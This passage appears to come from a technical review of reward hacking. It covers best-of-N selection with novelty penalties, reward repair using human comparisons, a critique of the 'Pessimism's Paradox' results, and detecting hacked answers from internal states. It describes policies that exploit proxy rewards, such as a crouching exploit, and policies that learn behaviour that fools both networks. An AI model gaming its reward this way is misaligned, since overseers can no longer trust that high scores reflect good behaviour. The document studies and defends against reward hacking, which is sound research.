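They tested this on best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes $N$ answers and the system returns the one with the highest reward. They trained the predictor only on answers to school mathematics questions from the GSM8K dataset. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the system chooses from 512 answers.

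| Test questions | Reward model alone | Novelty penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 71.5 | 80.3 | 81.1 |
| MATH-500, harder mathematics | 8.5 | 11.9 | 10.1 |
| BigBench-Hard, other reasoning | 1.7 | 22.1 | 11.0 |

With fewer answers to choose from, the reward model alone had reached 79.3%, 11.5% and 17.3%. Its scores fell on all three tests when it had more answers to choose from, and the penalty prevented much of that drop. But a penalty can only reduce the influence of a bad reward, not make the reward informative, and on the two unfamiliar kinds of question, ignoring the reward and picking the most typical answer worked best.

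The choice of features matters. At the best strength in the comparison, predicting the reward model's own features gave 81.0% on GSM8K, compared with 74.9% for predicting a random network's features.

In SARA, the predictor could target features from an early layer of the encoder, since the final latent may have lost whatever makes a movement unusual. If it were trained on all recordings, it would mainly flag behaviour outside the dataset and would not flag a stumble that was recorded but unlabelled. Training it only on the labelled segments could let it flag the stumble too, but also any rare good gait that nobody had labelled.

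Best-of-N selection is also a mild test because it leaves the language model unchanged. A policy trained against the penalised reward could learn to produce behaviour that both networks misjudge.

### Repairing the reward with new comparisons

The safeguards so far make a policy avoid doubtful behaviour without finding out whether it is good. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, ask people about it. Their method starts from a hand-written proxy and adds a learned correction $g$:

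$$\hat r(s,a,s') = \hat r_{\text{proxy}}(s,a,s') + g(s,a,s').$$

In each round, a policy is trained on the current reward and run, and people compare its trajectories with those of a reference policy. If the new policy has found an exploit, these comparisons are likely to show it.

The loss for $g$ combines a Bradley-Terry term with two penalties. One keeps $g$ near zero on pairs the original proxy already ranked correctly. The other keeps $g$ near zero on the winner of each pair the proxy ranked incorrectly, so the correction mostly lowers the loser's reward. This suits proxies that reward bad behaviour too highly. The penalties fade over the rounds in case the proxy has other faults. In simulations known for reward hacking, the method matched or beat the alternatives, including learning a reward from scratch, and needed substantially fewer comparisons.

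Such a correction would suit SARA better than adding the new labels to its two sets. If a policy exploits the reward by crouching and people reject the crouch in 20 comparisons, it joins hundreds of other segments in the non-preferred set. The simplified reward, $\cos(z_t, z^*)$, doesn't use the non-preferred prototype, so the rejections affect the reward only if retraining changes the encoder. A correction term could lower the reward for the crouch directly.

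SARA's similarity reward may also score rare good behaviour too low, and a loss that lowers rewards more readily than it raises them would correct this slowly. The method requires running each new policy, which offline learning is supposed to avoid.

### Does conservative training make hacking worse?

*Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) reports that a more conservative start led to more hacking later, which seems to contradict the advice to stay near the data.

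The researchers trained a language model on recorded preferences at three levels of conservatism, set by a coefficient $\beta$ that controls how closely the model stays to its original behaviour. They then trained each version further on the average score of three reward models while tracking its accuracy on mathematics questions. To measure hacking, they divided the proxy and the true reward each by its starting value, then added up the gap between them wherever it was positive. The totals were 31.1, 43.0 and 145.8 from the least to the most conservative version.

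Their explanation is a chain of causes. Conservative training makes the answers less varied, the narrower answers fall outside the reward models' training data, and further training exploits the resulting uncertainty. Their own measurements contradict most of it:

- The variety of answers, measured as entropy, was almost the same at all three levels (0.81 to 0.82). It rose slightly during later training in the most conservative version.
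- The proposition that entropy falls with $\beta$ comes with a proof that it rises.
- The cosine distance between the answers and the centre of the reward models' training data fell from 0.175 to 0.163 as $\beta$ rose. The most conservative version's answers were therefore closer to familiar data.

Only the last link has some support, since disagreement among the reward models rose from 1.80 to 2.09.

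The measure of hacking is also doubtful. The gap was negative for most of training, which means the proxy had grown less than the true reward, but the paper interprets it the other way round. In the least conservative version, the gap reached about −3 million. Dividing by a starting value close to zero can produce such numbers. For instance, if the first test found no correct answers and a later one found 36%, the formula would give about −3 million, and the supposed instability would be a large improvement.

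Three levels are also too few to support the claimed statistical significance, because three values fall into increasing order by chance one time in six. And $\beta$ controlled both the first stage and the strength of a penalty during later training, so the experiment doesn't show that the conservative start caused the differences.

If the answers closest to the centre of the training data are also the ones on which reward models disagree most, closeness to an average latent is a poor sign that a score is reliable. But the measured difference in distance is small and comes from a single experiment.

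*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) reports that, in its tests, a language model's internal states were less similar between hacked and normal answers than within either group, so the hacking was detectable from the latents. This is compatible with the previous finding because the two concern different comparisons. Suppose the centre of the data is $(1, 0)$, a normal answer is $(0.8, 0.6)$ and a hacked one is $(0.8, -0.6)$. Both answers have a cosine of 0.8 to the centre, but only 0.28 to each other. A monitor that compares behaviours with one another could therefore distinguish them, while a reward for closeness to the centre would be the same for both.
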